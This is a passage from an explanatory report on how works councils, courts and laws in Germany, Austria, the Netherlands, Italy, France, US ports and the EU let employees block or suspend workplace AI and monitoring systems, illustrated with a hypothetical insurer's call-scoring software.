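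The group works council then developed a five-level scale. At level 1, a system poses little or no danger to employees, and the existing IT agreement is enough. Level 2 covers systems that reduce employees' freedom to decide, and management must assess the risks and disclose certain information. Systems at levels 3 and 4, such as those with sensors that register behaviour, need advance approval or may be banned. Level 5 covers AI that could monitor behaviour or performance with consequences for pay. The council rejects such systems, and management may not introduce them without its consent. If an examination shows that the company can rule out the monitoring, the council can still agree in part.

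The Act already requires consent for the matters at level 5, namely monitoring (number 6) and the principles of pay (number 10), so this veto adds less to the law than it may seem to. Under the suitability test, many systems at the lower levels would need consent as well. In effect, the council has consented to the harmless ones in advance through a general IT agreement, and kept its attention for the rest. In exchange, according to Haipeter and colleagues, management no longer disputes in each case whether the council has a right at all. Haipeter and colleagues mention no clause barring management from taking a refusal to a conciliation committee, so the veto is probably suspensive here too.

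The manifesto also covers changes made after approval. Ranft and Wannöffel describe a board, with equal numbers from both sides, that meets every four weeks. It rates planned systems, can approve or reject them, and reconsiders the ratings of systems already in use. Such a board could review the insurer's stricter scoring model at its next meeting, without anyone having to cancel an agreement first.

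Members of the group works council told the researchers that they had rarely needed the veto, and that when they did, it was often because of a misunderstanding. Managers may drop or alter doubtful projects early because they expect a refusal, or the council may let most things pass. Interviews with council members cannot show which explanation is right, and the manifesto was only about a year old when the researchers wrote.

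Other companies would struggle to copy the arrangement. Nearly 80 percent of Telekom's workforce belonged to a union, and the group works council had its own IT committee. IBM's German company had a comparable AI agreement from 2020. But at Siemens, a larger industrial employer with a strong union, the council had no general agreement on AI by 2023 and was still responding to systems after the company had introduced them.

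### The conciliation committee

If talks fail, either side can call the conciliation committee, which follows the procedure in Section 76 of the Act. The employer and the works council appoint equal numbers of members, who may come from outside the company. The committee also has a neutral chair, often a labour court judge. If the sides cannot agree on the chair or the number of members, the labour court decides. It can reject a request to do so only if the committee obviously lacks jurisdiction over the dispute. Gehrmann and colleagues advise companies to avoid disagreement over the chair by listing acceptable candidates in the framework agreement and asking them in a fixed order.

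The committee discusses the matter and then votes without the chair. If there is no majority, the members discuss it again and the chair takes part in a second vote. Suppose the insurer and its works council each send three members. The insurer's draft would let team leaders see every employee's score, while the council's would show them only team averages.

In the first round, the employer's draft gets three votes for and three against, and fails. The chair votes in the second round, so four of the seven votes make a majority. If the chair supports the employer's draft, it passes four to three and binds the council. If the chair opposes it, it fails by the same margin, and the council's draft can pass instead.

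The chair cannot impose a solution alone. Suppose the chair proposes that only the employee and a trainer may see individual scores. If both sides reject the proposal, it loses by six votes to one. It passes if one side prefers it to the risk that the chair will vote for the other side's draft. This gives both sides a reason to move towards something the chair would accept, and the side that moves first may get more of what it wants. The two sides often settle before a vote.

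If the employer or the council appoints no members, or its members ignore the invitation, the chair and the members who attend decide without that side. Neither side can therefore delay or permanently block a decision by refusing to take part.

The employer pays for the procedure, including the fees of the chair and outside members. Members from the establishment get no fee. A council without funds can therefore insist on its right, and it risks little money by holding out. The expense also gives the employer a financial reason to settle. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend mediation as a much quicker and cheaper alternative, but a mediator cannot make a binding decision. The system stays off until the dispute is resolved, which can take months.

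Either side can challenge the ruling in the labour court. The committee must weigh the interests of the business and the employees fairly, and a party that thinks it exceeded its discretion has two weeks to file a challenge. Legal errors, such as a ruling on a matter outside the committee's competence, can also be challenged later. The court checks whether the committee stayed within its limits and does not substitute its own solution, so a party whose only complaint is that it lost the vote is unlikely to succeed.

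### What the committee cannot impose

The committee can overrule an employer only on matters where the council has an enforceable right. On 5 December 2024 the Hesse Regional Labour Court held that data protection law as such is not one of these matters. Works councils often want an agreement to state when the employer must delete personal data and where it may store them. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, the ruling makes clear that a council cannot compel an employer to accept such rules under number 6.

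The council loses a bargaining topic, but employees are still legally protected. The employer must still obey the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the council may check that it does. The two sides can also voluntarily write data protection rules into an agreement. But if the insurer refuses to discuss which country its transcripts are stored in, the council cannot expect the committee to order an answer.

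The boundary is less clear than the ruling may suggest. A rule that the insurer must delete call scores after thirty days protects personal data, but it also stops a manager from comparing an employee's performance over a year. That limits monitoring, so the rule also belongs to the core of number 6. A council that wants such a rule should justify it by the monitoring it prevents. It also has to consider that other regional courts do not have to follow the one in Hesse.

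### Why a refusal seldom lasts

Because of the committee, the German veto is suspensive in practice as well as in law. A dispute normally ends in a rule that the two sides negotiate or a majority of the committee imposes. The committee can in principle reject a system outright, but it has to take the employer's business interests into account. For most systems, it can find conditions that reconcile those interests with the employees' privacy, such as restricted access to the scores. Even after a rejection, the employer can propose a changed version.

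A final refusal is therefore most likely when the employer gives up, perhaps because the conditions would remove the benefit it wanted. The insurer, for example, may decide that scores that team leaders can't see are not worth the licence fee. If the employer persists, a council that wants to keep the system out must convince a neutral chair that no conditions would make the monitoring acceptable.

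## How courts stop a system that lacks consent

Suppose the insurer switches on its call-scoring software without negotiating. This breaks the Act, but a conciliation committee may need months to reach a ruling, and Section 87 contains no remedy in the meantime. To stop the software before then, the works council needs a court order, and the courts had to develop much of the law on such orders themselves.

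### The claim to stop a measure

Until 1994 the Federal Labour Court allowed such orders only under Section 23(3) of the Act, which requires a gross breach by the employer. A breach is gross if it is objectively serious and obvious, and repeated breaches usually qualify. An employer introducing one doubtful program for the first time could therefore hope to keep it running. The court adopted this restriction in February 1983, but most lower courts refused to follow it, and another panel of the same court disagreed in 1985.

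The court reversed itself on 3 May 1994. The case, published by Haufe as *Unterlassungsanspruch des Betriebsrats bei Verletzung von Mitbestimmungsrechten aus § 87 BetrVG*, concerned a large retail store whose manager had redistributed voluntary bonuses among the staff without the works council's consent. The judges held that employer and council have a lasting legal relationship, much like that between parties to a contract, and that the Act requires both to cooperate in good faith. The employer must therefore not do anything that frustrates the council's right. Under Section 87, the council no longer has to show a gross breach.

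The Act's rules for shipping supported this reading. A ship's captain may make a provisional arrangement without the agreement of the crew's representatives if running the ship urgently requires it. Section 87 has no such exception, so the judges concluded that parliament did not want employers to act alone, even temporarily. They left open whether a real emergency could justify doing so.

The judges reasoned that the conciliation committee, which the Act provides to settle disputes, is no substitute for a stop order because it does nothing about the period before its ruling, when the employer may make changes that are hard to reverse. Sending the council to the committee would also make the council responsible for starting proceedings, which it has no reason to do when, as is often the case, it doesn't want the change at all. A stop order puts that burden back on the employer, which has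 to seek agreement or call the committee if it wants to go ahead.

Critics feared that councils would use the new claim to block whatever they disliked. The court thought this fear unfounded, because the judges who hear the claim also decide whether the council has a right in the first place.

The council in the 1994 case still lost because it had asked the court to forbid every future change to the bonuses, including some that the employer could lawfully make alone. If an application covers even one action that the employer may lawfully take alone, the court has to reject all of it and may not narrow it to the justified part. A council that asked a court to ban "all AI" at the insurer would probably fail for the same reason, since some AI records nothing about employees. The council has to name the system and, if only one of the system's functions monitors people, that function.

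A council can also lose the claim through its own conduct. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Unterlassungsansprüche* (2019), in rare and especially serious cases an employer can object that the council is abusing its right. A council that refused consent and then kept the conciliation committee from meeting would run this risk.

### The claim to undo it

An order to stop applies only to the future. If the insurer stops scoring calls on Monday but keeps the scores from the past six months, managers can still use them to rank staff. The council can also demand that the employer remove the unlawful state it has created. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Betriebsrat* (2015), a decision on working time, treats this right as settled law. The council could ask the court to order the insurer to disable the software. It could also argue that the stored scores are part of the unlawful state and must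 be deleted, and it should expressly request their deletion.

### Interim orders

Ordinary proceedings are slow, and the council can normally enforce the result only once it is final. For example, the blood donation service's Facebook page went online on 15 April 2013, according to the ruling's text on the legal database Omnilex (2016). The Landesarbeitsgericht Düsseldorf ruled in January 2015 and the Federal Labour Court in December 2016, three years and eight months after the launch.

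A council that cannot wait for a judgment can apply for an interim order. It has to make a credible case that the measure needs its consent and lacks it, and that the matter is urgent because a later judgment would come too late to protect the right. Sworn statements can be enough to show both. In 1994 the Federal Labour Court said that judges deciding on urgency can weigh how serious the breach is and how much the measure matters to the employer and the workforce. The insurer could argue that its call centre would break down without the software, while the council could point to the pressure on staff whose every call gets a score.

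*Einstweiliges Verfügungsverfahren* (LArbG München, 2023), a regional labour court decision on remote work, confirms that councils can enforce the stop claim through an interim order. Courts usually refuse the order if doubts about the council's right mean it might well lose the main proceedings. An employer that has repeatedly offered to talk is also in a better position. The council in the Hamburg ChatGPT case sought an interim order and failed.

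The council also runs little financial risk. In ordinary civil cases, a party that obtains an interim order without good grounds has to pay for the damage the order causes, but the law on labour courts excludes this liability in disputes under the Works Constitution Act. Without this exclusion, a council, which has no assets, could hardly ask a court to halt an expensive system.

A dispute in Wesel shows how quickly a court can act. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a company used camera images to check whether its employees kept their distance. Schulke and Papke report that it sent the files abroad, where they were anonymised. The works council brought urgent proceedings, according to Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht Juni 2020* (2020), and on 24 April 2020 the Wesel labour court ruled that the company had breached the council's right of codetermination. Germany's federal and state governments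 had agreed on general distance rules on 22 March, so the monitoring, the application and the decision probably all fell within about five weeks.

The pandemic made the Wesel dispute urgent for both sides, and the company was processing pictures of its employees every day. In the Facebook case, monitoring depended on whether a visitor wrote about a nurse. Most workplace AI systems resemble the Wesel cameras because they collect data continuously. But a court may see less urgency in a system that has run for a year without complaint, so a council that delays weakens its case.

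Such orders usually last only until the employer's measure is approved. In Arbeitsgericht München's *9 BVGa 52/15* (2015), an employer had banned private mobile phones during working hours. The court forbade the ban for as long as neither the council nor a conciliation committee had approved it. An order with the same condition against the scoring software would let the insurer switch it back on once it had consent, without returning to court.

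### What disobedience costs

After a court order, the insurer still has to turn the system off itself. If it ignores the order, the council can ask the court to impose a fine, provided the court has threatened one beforehand. In ordinary civil cases the fine can reach 250,000 euros, but under Section 23(3), quoted in DGB Rechtsschutz's *§ 23 Abs 3 BetrVG*, the maximum is 10,000 euros. The same provision also lets a trade union with members in the establishment apply to the court.

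In Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 77/10* (2012), an airline had repeatedly let ground staff work through breaks it had agreed with the council. The labour court threatened fines of up to 250,000 euros, and the Federal Labour Court reduced the maximum to 10,000 euros per breach. A decision of 5 October 2010, reproduced by Omnilex (2010), rules out detention against employers under both Section 23(3) and the general stop claim, although civil courts can otherwise order it when they cannot collect a fine. The judges reasoned that the general claim should not carry harsher penalties than Section 23(3), since it does not require a gross breach.

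The ceiling applies to each breach, so the total depends on how the court counts breaches. Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZB 7/25* (2025) concerns a large municipal hospital operator in Berlin. In 2019 a court had forbidden it to assign shifts without the council's consent, but in August 2022 one department worked to a roster that the council had rejected. The operator wanted to count the roster as one breach, but the judges counted each shift and found 395 breaches, because the 2019 order prohibited assigning work to individual employees without consent. Loschelder (2026) reports the same reasoning in a parallel case.

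The labour court had set fines of 1,000 euros per breach, 395,000 euros in total. The regional court cut the rate to 100 euros, and the Federal Labour Court let the resulting 39,500 euros stand on 22 September 2025, more than three years after the breach. That was roughly fourteen minutes of revenue for the hospital operator, which took in about 1.5 billion euros a year but was making heavy losses. Courts have to consider an offender's finances, its fault and what it gained by disobeying. The council had applied for fines over 8,198 breaches up to November 2022 alone, so the total could still grow. In another Berlin case, LAG Berlin-Brandenburg (2017) fined a hospital 88,000 euros for violating a 2014 order.

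For software, the wording of the order can therefore matter more than the ceiling on the fine for each breach. Suppose the insurer scores 200 employees each day and ignores an order for 20 working days. If the order forbids running the software and each day counts as one breach, there are 20 breaches and the maximum fine is 200,000 euros. If it forbids scoring any employee and each person scored each day counts as a breach, there are 4,000 breaches and the maximum is, in theory, 40 million euros. Even at the hospital's rate of 100 euros per breach, the fine would be 400,000 euros. Judges may reduce the total for repeated breaches, but a council should still ask for the second wording.

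### Void instructions and usable evidence

A measure that needed consent under Section 87 and lacks it has no legal effect on the individual employee, so staff need not follow instructions based on it. In 1994 the Federal Labour Court found this protection too weak to make a stop claim unnecessary. An employee who refuses risks being wrong about the council's right, and would then be in breach of duty. The judges also thought it practically impossible to get all the affected employees to refuse together. Refusal also cannot stop a program that scores recorded calls, because the program works whether or not the agents cooperate.

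The protection is also limited when an employer uses its data as evidence in court. The June 2023 ruling on works agreements and evidence arose from a case in which a foundry accused an employee of missing an overtime shift on 2 June 2018. *Germany / Federal Labour Court / 2 AZR 296/22* (2023), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), reports that the employee had entered the premises but, according to the employer, a clearly marked camera at the gate showed the employee leaving before the shift. The foundry dismissed the employee, who, according to the consultancy PwC, objected that a works agreement prohibited evaluating the footage.

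Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruled that an employer may use openly made video recordings to prove an intentional breach of contract, even if the surveillance did not fully comply with data protection law, according to POELLATH's *BAG decides on open video surveillance* (2023). The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint in February 2024, according to the case history in the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Offene Videoüberwachung* (2023).

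This reasoning does not depend on the council having consented to the camera, so a court might also admit data from a system that lacked consent. But the ruling fits call scores badly, because a low score usually indicates poor performance rather than a deliberate breach, and software that analyses calls in the background is less visible than a camera with a sign beside it. An employer that relied on the foundry case to dismiss a slow agent might therefore lose.

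### When a council changes its mind

All these remedies apply only when the council has not consented. A council that regrets an agreement it signed is in a much weaker position, because under Section 77 the old terms stay in force after it gives notice to terminate, until new terms replace them. Lawyers call this continuing effect (*Nachwirkung*).

If the council gives three months' notice on 1 March, the agreement ends around 1 June, but the insurer may go on scoring calls under the old conditions while the two sides negotiate stricter terms or wait for the committee. No court will order a stop during that time because the permission remains in effect, so the insurer has little reason to hurry.

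Giving notice can leave employees worse off. Continuing effect covers only the matters on which the committee can rule. If the agreement also contains voluntary promises, for example on where the insurer stores its transcripts, those may lapse while the permission to run the system remains in force. Courts may keep both parts in force if one makes no sense without the other. Before it cancels, a council should still find out which terms it would lose.

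Parties that want to exclude continuing effect may need more than a fixed end date, because the statutory rule also applies to agreements that expire. With a clear exclusion, the insurer loses its permission on 1 June and needs new consent to keep using the system. If it continues without consent, the council can use the stop claim, and the time pressure shifts to the employer. Ranft and Wannöffel's model agreement has a separate clause on termination and continuing effect, which may be one of the most important clauses to negotiate for AI.

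A council that has consented to a system can still object to uses that the agreement forbids. If the agreement bars the insurer from showing scores to team leaders and the insurer does so anyway, the council can demand that it stop, because the courts enforce signed agreements as well as the right to negotiate them. The airline case about missed breaks was based on such an agreement. A court order would end the forbidden use and leave the rest of the software running.

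### Switch-off rights in agreements

An employer and a council can also agree in advance on when a system must be switched off. *German Workers' Councils Win AI Audit and Shutdown Powers* (2026), a June article from the news service boerse-global, describes a proposal for such a clause. The headline is misleading, because no German law had granted councils this power. The proposal is model wording for works agreements, taken from a guide by Wolfgang Goricnik for the Salzburg Chamber of Labour, one of the Austrian bodies that represent employees by law. It binds an Austrian employer only after the employer signs an agreement that includes it.

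According to the article, the guide would let the works council shut down systems that violate rules. The article does not specify which rules or who would carry out the shutdown, and the clause's effectiveness depends on both. A council rarely has administrator access to company software, so the IT department would have to act on its request. The guide also calls for technical access to log files and training data, without which a council would struggle to prove a violation.

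If an Austrian employer ignored the request, the council would still have to go to court. An Austrian Supreme Court decision, summarised in OGH (2008), allows councils to enforce their participation rights by suing to stop or undo a measure and by seeking interim orders. A precise clause would help even then, because the judges would mainly have to establish whether the agreed event had occurred.

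At the insurer, the event could be someone outside a named group opening an individual employee's scores. The clause could require the head of IT to disable the scoring function within a day of the council's written request, and allow a restart only after both sides agree on the cause. It should also specify who decides whether a violation occurred if the insurer disputes it. Otherwise, the insurer could keep the system on simply by disagreeing.

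Companies rarely publish their works agreements, so it is hard to tell how many contain a power like this. Deutsche Telekom's joint board comes close, but employee representatives hold only half its seats and cannot order a shutdown alone.

### Orders about procedure

When a court stops the scoring software, it decides only that the insurer needed consent and did not have it. It does not examine whether the scores are accurate or whether the software treats customers badly. If the council agrees the next day, the insurer may restart the same program unchanged. A court would not issue this kind of order against a dangerous system that had all the required consent.

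In the Berlin case, the hospital defended disobeying the order by arguing that it had to assign staff without consent to protect patients' lives. The judges replied that it should have planned early enough for a conciliation committee to rule in time, and that it had not shown that it did. It had given the works council the August roster on 27 July. A hospital that introduced AI to monitor patients without the works council's consent could make a similar argument against an interim order, and the court would have to weigh the risk to patients of switching the system off. The council would not have to prove that the system was unsafe, and an order in its favour would not establish that the system was unsafe.

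## How other countries build the right

In Germany, an employer can't turn on a disputed monitoring system until the works council agrees or a committee settles the dispute. Austria, the Netherlands and Italy also require consent for workplace monitoring, but they differ on who gives it and who can override a refusal. France requires only consultation, but its courts suspend AI tools that employers introduce before consultation is complete. Dockworkers on the US East Coast won a veto over automation by contract rather than statute.

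In the table, "default" means what happens while there is no agreement.

| | Holder | Trigger | Default | Who can override | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Works council | System able to monitor employees | Stays off | Conciliation committee | Court order, fines |
| Austria, section 96 | Works council | Monitoring that touches human dignity | Stays off | Nobody | Court order to stop and remove |
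| Austria, section 96a | Works council | Automated processing of employee data beyond basic details | Stays off | Conciliation body | Court order to stop and remove |
| Netherlands | Works council | Rules on employee data or on systems able to monitor | Stays off | Local court | Decision void if the council objects within a month |
| Italy | Union representatives | Equipment that allows remote monitoring, except work tools | Stays off | Labour inspectorate | Criminal penalty, court order |
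| France | Elected staff committee | New technology or major changes to working conditions | Stays off during consultation | Employer, after consultation | Suspension, financial penalty |
| US East Coast ports | Union | Fully automated terminals and equipment | Banned until 2030 | Nobody, unless the union agrees | Arbitration, courts |

The strongest rights cover the narrowest range of technology. Nobody can overrule an Austrian works council on monitoring that touches human dignity, but much monitoring falls outside that category. A French committee can give an opinion on most new technology, but the employer can ignore it. Seven arrangements are too few to establish a rule, though the pattern is plausible, since employers could hardly accept a final veto over all the software they use.

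### Austria's two kinds of consent

Under Section 96 of Austria's Labour Constitution Act, certain measures are legally valid only if the works council consents. According to JUSLINE's *§ 96 ArbVG Zustimmungspflichtige Maßnahmen*, they include technical systems for monitoring employees if the systems affect human dignity. The Administrative Court held in VwGH (1993) that the consent requirement rules out conciliation of any kind. If the council refuses, the employer can drop the system, change it or argue that it does not affect human dignity.

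Courts decide many cases on that last argument. The Administrative Court found that an employer may make staff wear a visible identity card without consent. The Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof, OGH) has been stricter about technology. OGH (2002) concerned a telephone system that logged the extension, number, time, length and cost of outgoing calls. Employees could mark a call as private, which hid part of the number. The appeal court had sided with the employer, which wanted to control costs, but the Supreme Court restored a ban on using the system without the council's consent.

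Four years later, in OGH (2006), the same court upheld an interim ban on fingerprint scanners that a hospital with about 430 employees had introduced in March 2006 to record working hours. The judges explained that the intensity of the monitoring matters, and that it depends on whether a person or a machine does the checking, how long it lasts, how much data it combines and how sensitive the data are. They noted that German law also gives councils a say over fingerprint scanners, but without making dignity a condition. OGH (2022) confirmed that in Austria a system's ability to monitor people is not enough to give councils a say.

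In *Mitbestimmung von Betriebsräten:innen bei der Einführung von KI-Tools*, a set of University of Salzburg slides on AI, Elias Felten points to a weakness in this test. Courts weigh the employees' interests against the employer's, so the more a company needs the software, the less its monitoring "touches" dignity. Felten expects that AI tools will soon have hardly any adequate alternatives. If that is right, Austria's absolute veto could cover fewer AI tools as companies come to depend on them.

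Section 96a, the fallback rule on "replaceable consent", covers automated processing of employees' data beyond general personal details and qualifications (JUSLINE, *§ 96a ArbVG Ersetzbare Zustimmung*). The employer doesn't need the council's consent if it uses the data only to meet obligations under the law, a collective rule or the employment contract. Felten concludes that almost any program that handles employee data needs consent, with or without AI. If the council refuses, a conciliation body can consent instead. The Supreme Court held in a separate decision of June 2006 that a system without consent from either body is unlawful (OGH 2006).

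The insurer's call-scoring software would probably fall under section 96, because it constantly assesses every agent. A log of who uses the company's AI assistant might need only replaceable consent. Felten also says recruitment software might count as a staff questionnaire, since choosing an AI's criteria for ranking applicants resembles choosing the questions to ask them. Questionnaires that go beyond basic details and qualifications also fall under section 96, so the council could block such software permanently.

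Austrian councils can also withdraw consent more easily than German ones. If an agreement under section 96 has no fixed term, either side can cancel it in writing at any time without notice, and under the Act its terms do not continue to apply afterwards. A council could therefore withdraw permission for the scoring software by letter, and the insurer would have to switch it off. An employer that foresees this will insist on a fixed term before it invests.

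In Austrian workplaces without a works council, control measures require each employee's consent instead, according to JUSLINE's *§ 10 AVRAG Kontrollmaßnahmen*. Employees can revoke their consent as easily as a works council can, unless they have agreed a duration in writing. However, some may consent because they fear losing their jobs.

In November 2026, the Austrian trade union federation (ÖGB) saw a new test for these rules in "Smart Reports", a function from the AI company Anthropic that lets companies analyse how their staff use AI. Under certain settings, the reports can identify individual employees. ÖGB's *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026) warns about the function, and the federation wants employers to involve works councils before buying software rather than after installing it.

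### A judge in the Netherlands, an inspectorate in Italy

Dutch companies with at least 50 people must have a works council. Article 27 of the Works Councils Act requires the council's consent to rules on employees' personal data and on systems "aimed at or suitable for" observing attendance, behaviour or performance. The German statute uses the word "designed", which judges had to interpret to include systems that are merely suitable for monitoring.

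If the council refuses, the employer can ask the local court for permission. The judge may grant it only if the refusal is unreasonable or if compelling organisational, economic or social reasons require the decision. A German conciliation committee can write its own compromise, whereas the Dutch judge rules on the employer's proposal. An insurer that proposes to show every score to every manager therefore risks losing altogether, so it has a reason to make a moderate proposal from the start.

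A decision taken without consent or permission stays valid unless the council declares it void in writing within one month of hearing about it or noticing that the employer is carrying it out. The council can then ask the court to forbid the employer to act on the decision. A council that misses the deadline loses this remedy, even if the employer was plainly in the wrong. For AI, it could be hard to establish when the month starts, since a council may notice a function inside existing software long after it was activated.

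Major investments in technology also fall under Article 25, which gives the council a right to advise. If the employer departs from the advice, it must normally wait a month, during which the council can appeal to a specialised chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The judges examine whether the employer could reasonably have reached its decision, so a Dutch council can challenge the substance of some decisions it cannot veto.

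Italy gives the right to unions. Article 4 of the Workers' Statute of 1970 restricts equipment that also makes it possible to monitor workers remotely. An employer may install it only for organisational or production needs, safety at work or the protection of company property, and must first reach an agreement with the union representatives in the company. If talks fail, the labour inspectorate can issue a permit instead. An employer without union representatives has to apply to the inspectorate, so the rule also protects staff who have never elected representatives. In Germany, employees without a works council have no comparable protection.

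Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, held in 2017 that employees' individual consent cannot replace the agreement or the permit, because each employee is in a weaker position than the employer. Austria accepts individual consent in the same situation.

A 2015 reform exempted attendance systems and the tools that employees use to do their work. In a 2017 circular on call centres, the inspectorate counted software that shows an agent the caller's customer file as a work tool, but not software that records in near real time whether each agent is talking, free or on a break. It saw no grounds for permitting such monitoring at all. The insurer's scoring software resembles this monitoring more than it resembles a customer file, so it would have trouble obtaining a permit. An AI assistant that drafts letters is harder to classify because it both does the work and records the worker.

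Breaking Article 4 is a criminal offence, but the ordinary fine is at most about 1,550 euros. Unions can also ask a judge to stop the employer's conduct on the ground that it bypasses them.

### How French courts enforce consultation

French employees elect a social and economic committee (*comité social et économique*, CSE). In companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult it before introducing new technology. The committee gives an opinion and the employer replies with reasons, but then decides alone. The committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If it gives none by then, the law treats its opinion as negative and the employer can proceed. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* warns companies to expect a delay of one or two months.

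On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, ruled against a company that had introduced AI tools before it finished consulting its committee. The law firm CMS describes the case in its commentary *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*. In January 2024 the company told the committee about its plans for new AI applications but refused to consult it. The committee sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the committee went back to court because employees were already using the tools. The company replied that it was only testing them.

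The judge found that the pilot was already a first stage of deployment. According to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a labour law journal, all the employees concerned were using the tools at least partly under real conditions. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of 1,000 euros for each infringement, and awarded the committee 5,000 euros in provisional damages. The journal's commentary suggests that a company may still try out several products on a few employees before choosing one, since it has not yet decided anything.

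In July 2025 the court in Créteil suspended the use of generative AI at a press group. The journalists' union SNJ reports that management had to deactivate all such tools until the consultation ended, or pay 1,000 euros a day. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, this was the first French decision to expressly classify AI as a new technology under the Labour Code.

Not every AI tool counts as new, however. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) concerned two tools at the public broadcaster France Télévisions. One, MedIAGen, gave staff secure access to generative AI and let them build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since 2024 without any consultation. The judge suspended it, with a penalty of 1,500 euros a day for up to six months.

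The judge allowed the broadcaster to keep using Raiponse, a chatbot that answers questions about personnel matters. The broadcaster had consulted the committee about the first version in 2022, and the new version replaced its older language technology with a large language model. The judge found that the new version covered more topics and documents but had no new function likely to affect the staff. That is debatable, since a large language model can make up an answer in a way that a simpler chatbot may not. The committee had warned that a wrong answer could lead employees to give up their rights. The judge replied that the old version had also been wrong about 15 percent of the time.

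A court can order consultation over AI because its use has changed, even if the technology has changed little. The software company CS Group planned two new programs to replace one in which employees listed their skills. Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) found that the old program already used AI and that the new ones did not do substantially more. But only two business units had used the old program, whereas the new ones would cover all employees and supply data for annual appraisals. The judge therefore ordered a consultation and suspended the rollout. The penalty for ignoring the suspension was 500 euros a day for up to 90 days, or 45,000 euros at most, which a company with more than 2,200 employees could probably afford.

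Twelve days later, an employer won a case over a voluntary four-month staff trial of Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot 365. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports that the Paris court annulled the company committee's appointment of an expert to examine the project. The company had not yet decided on a permanent rollout, and the tool was not tied to particular tasks or jobs. The judge also refused to treat higher productivity as a health risk in itself. The committee had relied on the rule about major changes to working conditions. CMS's lawyers doubt that the rule on new technology would have helped it, because they consider the effects on staff purely hypothetical.

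On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it may be elsewhere. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) describes the case of a specialist media company that had issued rules for using ChatGPT and put an editorial assistant on its intranet that could transcribe recordings, rephrase texts and suggest headlines. The court suspended the tools until the works council consultation ended. It made no difference that some employees had already used AI on their own initiative.

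Unlike the Hamburg court in its ChatGPT decision, the French judges asked how the tools would change the work. Under that approach, even a system that records nothing about staff, such as the supermarket's forecasting model, could require consultation if it changed how employees worked.

Employers' lawyers consider some of this reasoning legally doubtful. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* argues that judges stretch the Labour Code in favour of the committees. Disputes have continued. In September 2026 a court suspended a plan to cut eight jobs in connection with AI at the press group Gisi, according to Boursorama's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* (2026). Later that month a union at the Paris transport company RATP formally complained that management had not consulted staff representatives about AI. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) notes that workplace elections were due three weeks later, so the union may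 have had more than one reason to complain.

A French suspension ends when the consultation ends. The insurer could then switch on its scoring software unchanged, even if every committee member had opposed it.

### The dockworkers' contract

US law gives employees no general right to veto technology, but a union can bargain for one. Members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. They ratified a new master contract with the employers' alliance in February 2025, and it runs until 30 September 2030.

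The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, but must agree with the union on staffing and workforce protections. The settlement reportedly guarantees new jobs for dockworkers when employers add semi-automated cranes.

The contract applies when jobs would be lost, so it would cover even a crane that recorded nothing about its operator. The dockworkers won their terms by closing the ports. German works councils cannot use that kind of pressure, and few groups of employees could do as much damage in three days. The ban also ends with the contract unless the union wins it again in 2030, and the union could trade it away earlier for higher pay.

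### Do absolute vetoes lead to more refusals?

A council that nobody can overrule might refuse more often, or refusals might become rare because employers stop proposing systems they expect it to reject. There seem to be no statistics that could settle the question. A useful count for Austria would have to include projects that employers abandoned before asking the council, and companies have little reason to publish those.

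The Austrian court cases don't fill the gap, because they arose only where an employer went ahead without consent. But they do show that two councils did not reject the technology altogether. The council in the telephone case said it had been willing to sign an agreement on the system, and the hospital's council objected to fingerprints but suggested magnetic cards. Deutsche Telekom's group works council likewise reported that it rarely needed its negotiated veto, and the dockworkers accepted semi-automated cranes in return for jobs.

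Employers may still have dropped their boldest plans before anyone could veto them. If so, a count of refusals understates the veto's effect, and some of the abandoned systems may have been harmless or useful.

### The European minimum

Article 26(7) of the European Union's AI Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but the EU does not require member states to give employees a veto over AI. The insurer could meet this duty by sending a notice, then start scoring calls. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months.

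Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and allow collective agreements to do the same. The consent rules in Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and Italy can therefore apply alongside the Act. In 2025 the Austrian union GPA called on its government to use this provision to make works council participation compulsory. It also wanted clear legal consequences for defective AI systems, including taking them out of operation.

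The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems or change them substantially. They must also review the effects of these systems at least every two years, with the representatives involved. If a review finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or stopping its use. The platform, rather than its workers, still initially decides whether to stop using a system.

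Unions want similar rules for all employees. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. Parliament's proposal centres on information, consultation and human review, and would not give employee representatives a right to refuse. The same month, the Commission began consulting employers and unions on a planned Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the topics. As of early December 2026 the EU had no general law on algorithmic management.

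## How safety representatives stop dangerous work at once

The rights described so far depend on negotiation or a court, and even an interim order can take weeks. In several countries, employees or their union choose a colleague as safety representative, to look after health and safety. When work endangers life or health, labour law lets this representative order it to stop immediately. This safety stop is the closest thing in labour law to an emergency switch that management does not control. A state inspector can review the order soon afterwards.

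### The Swedish rule

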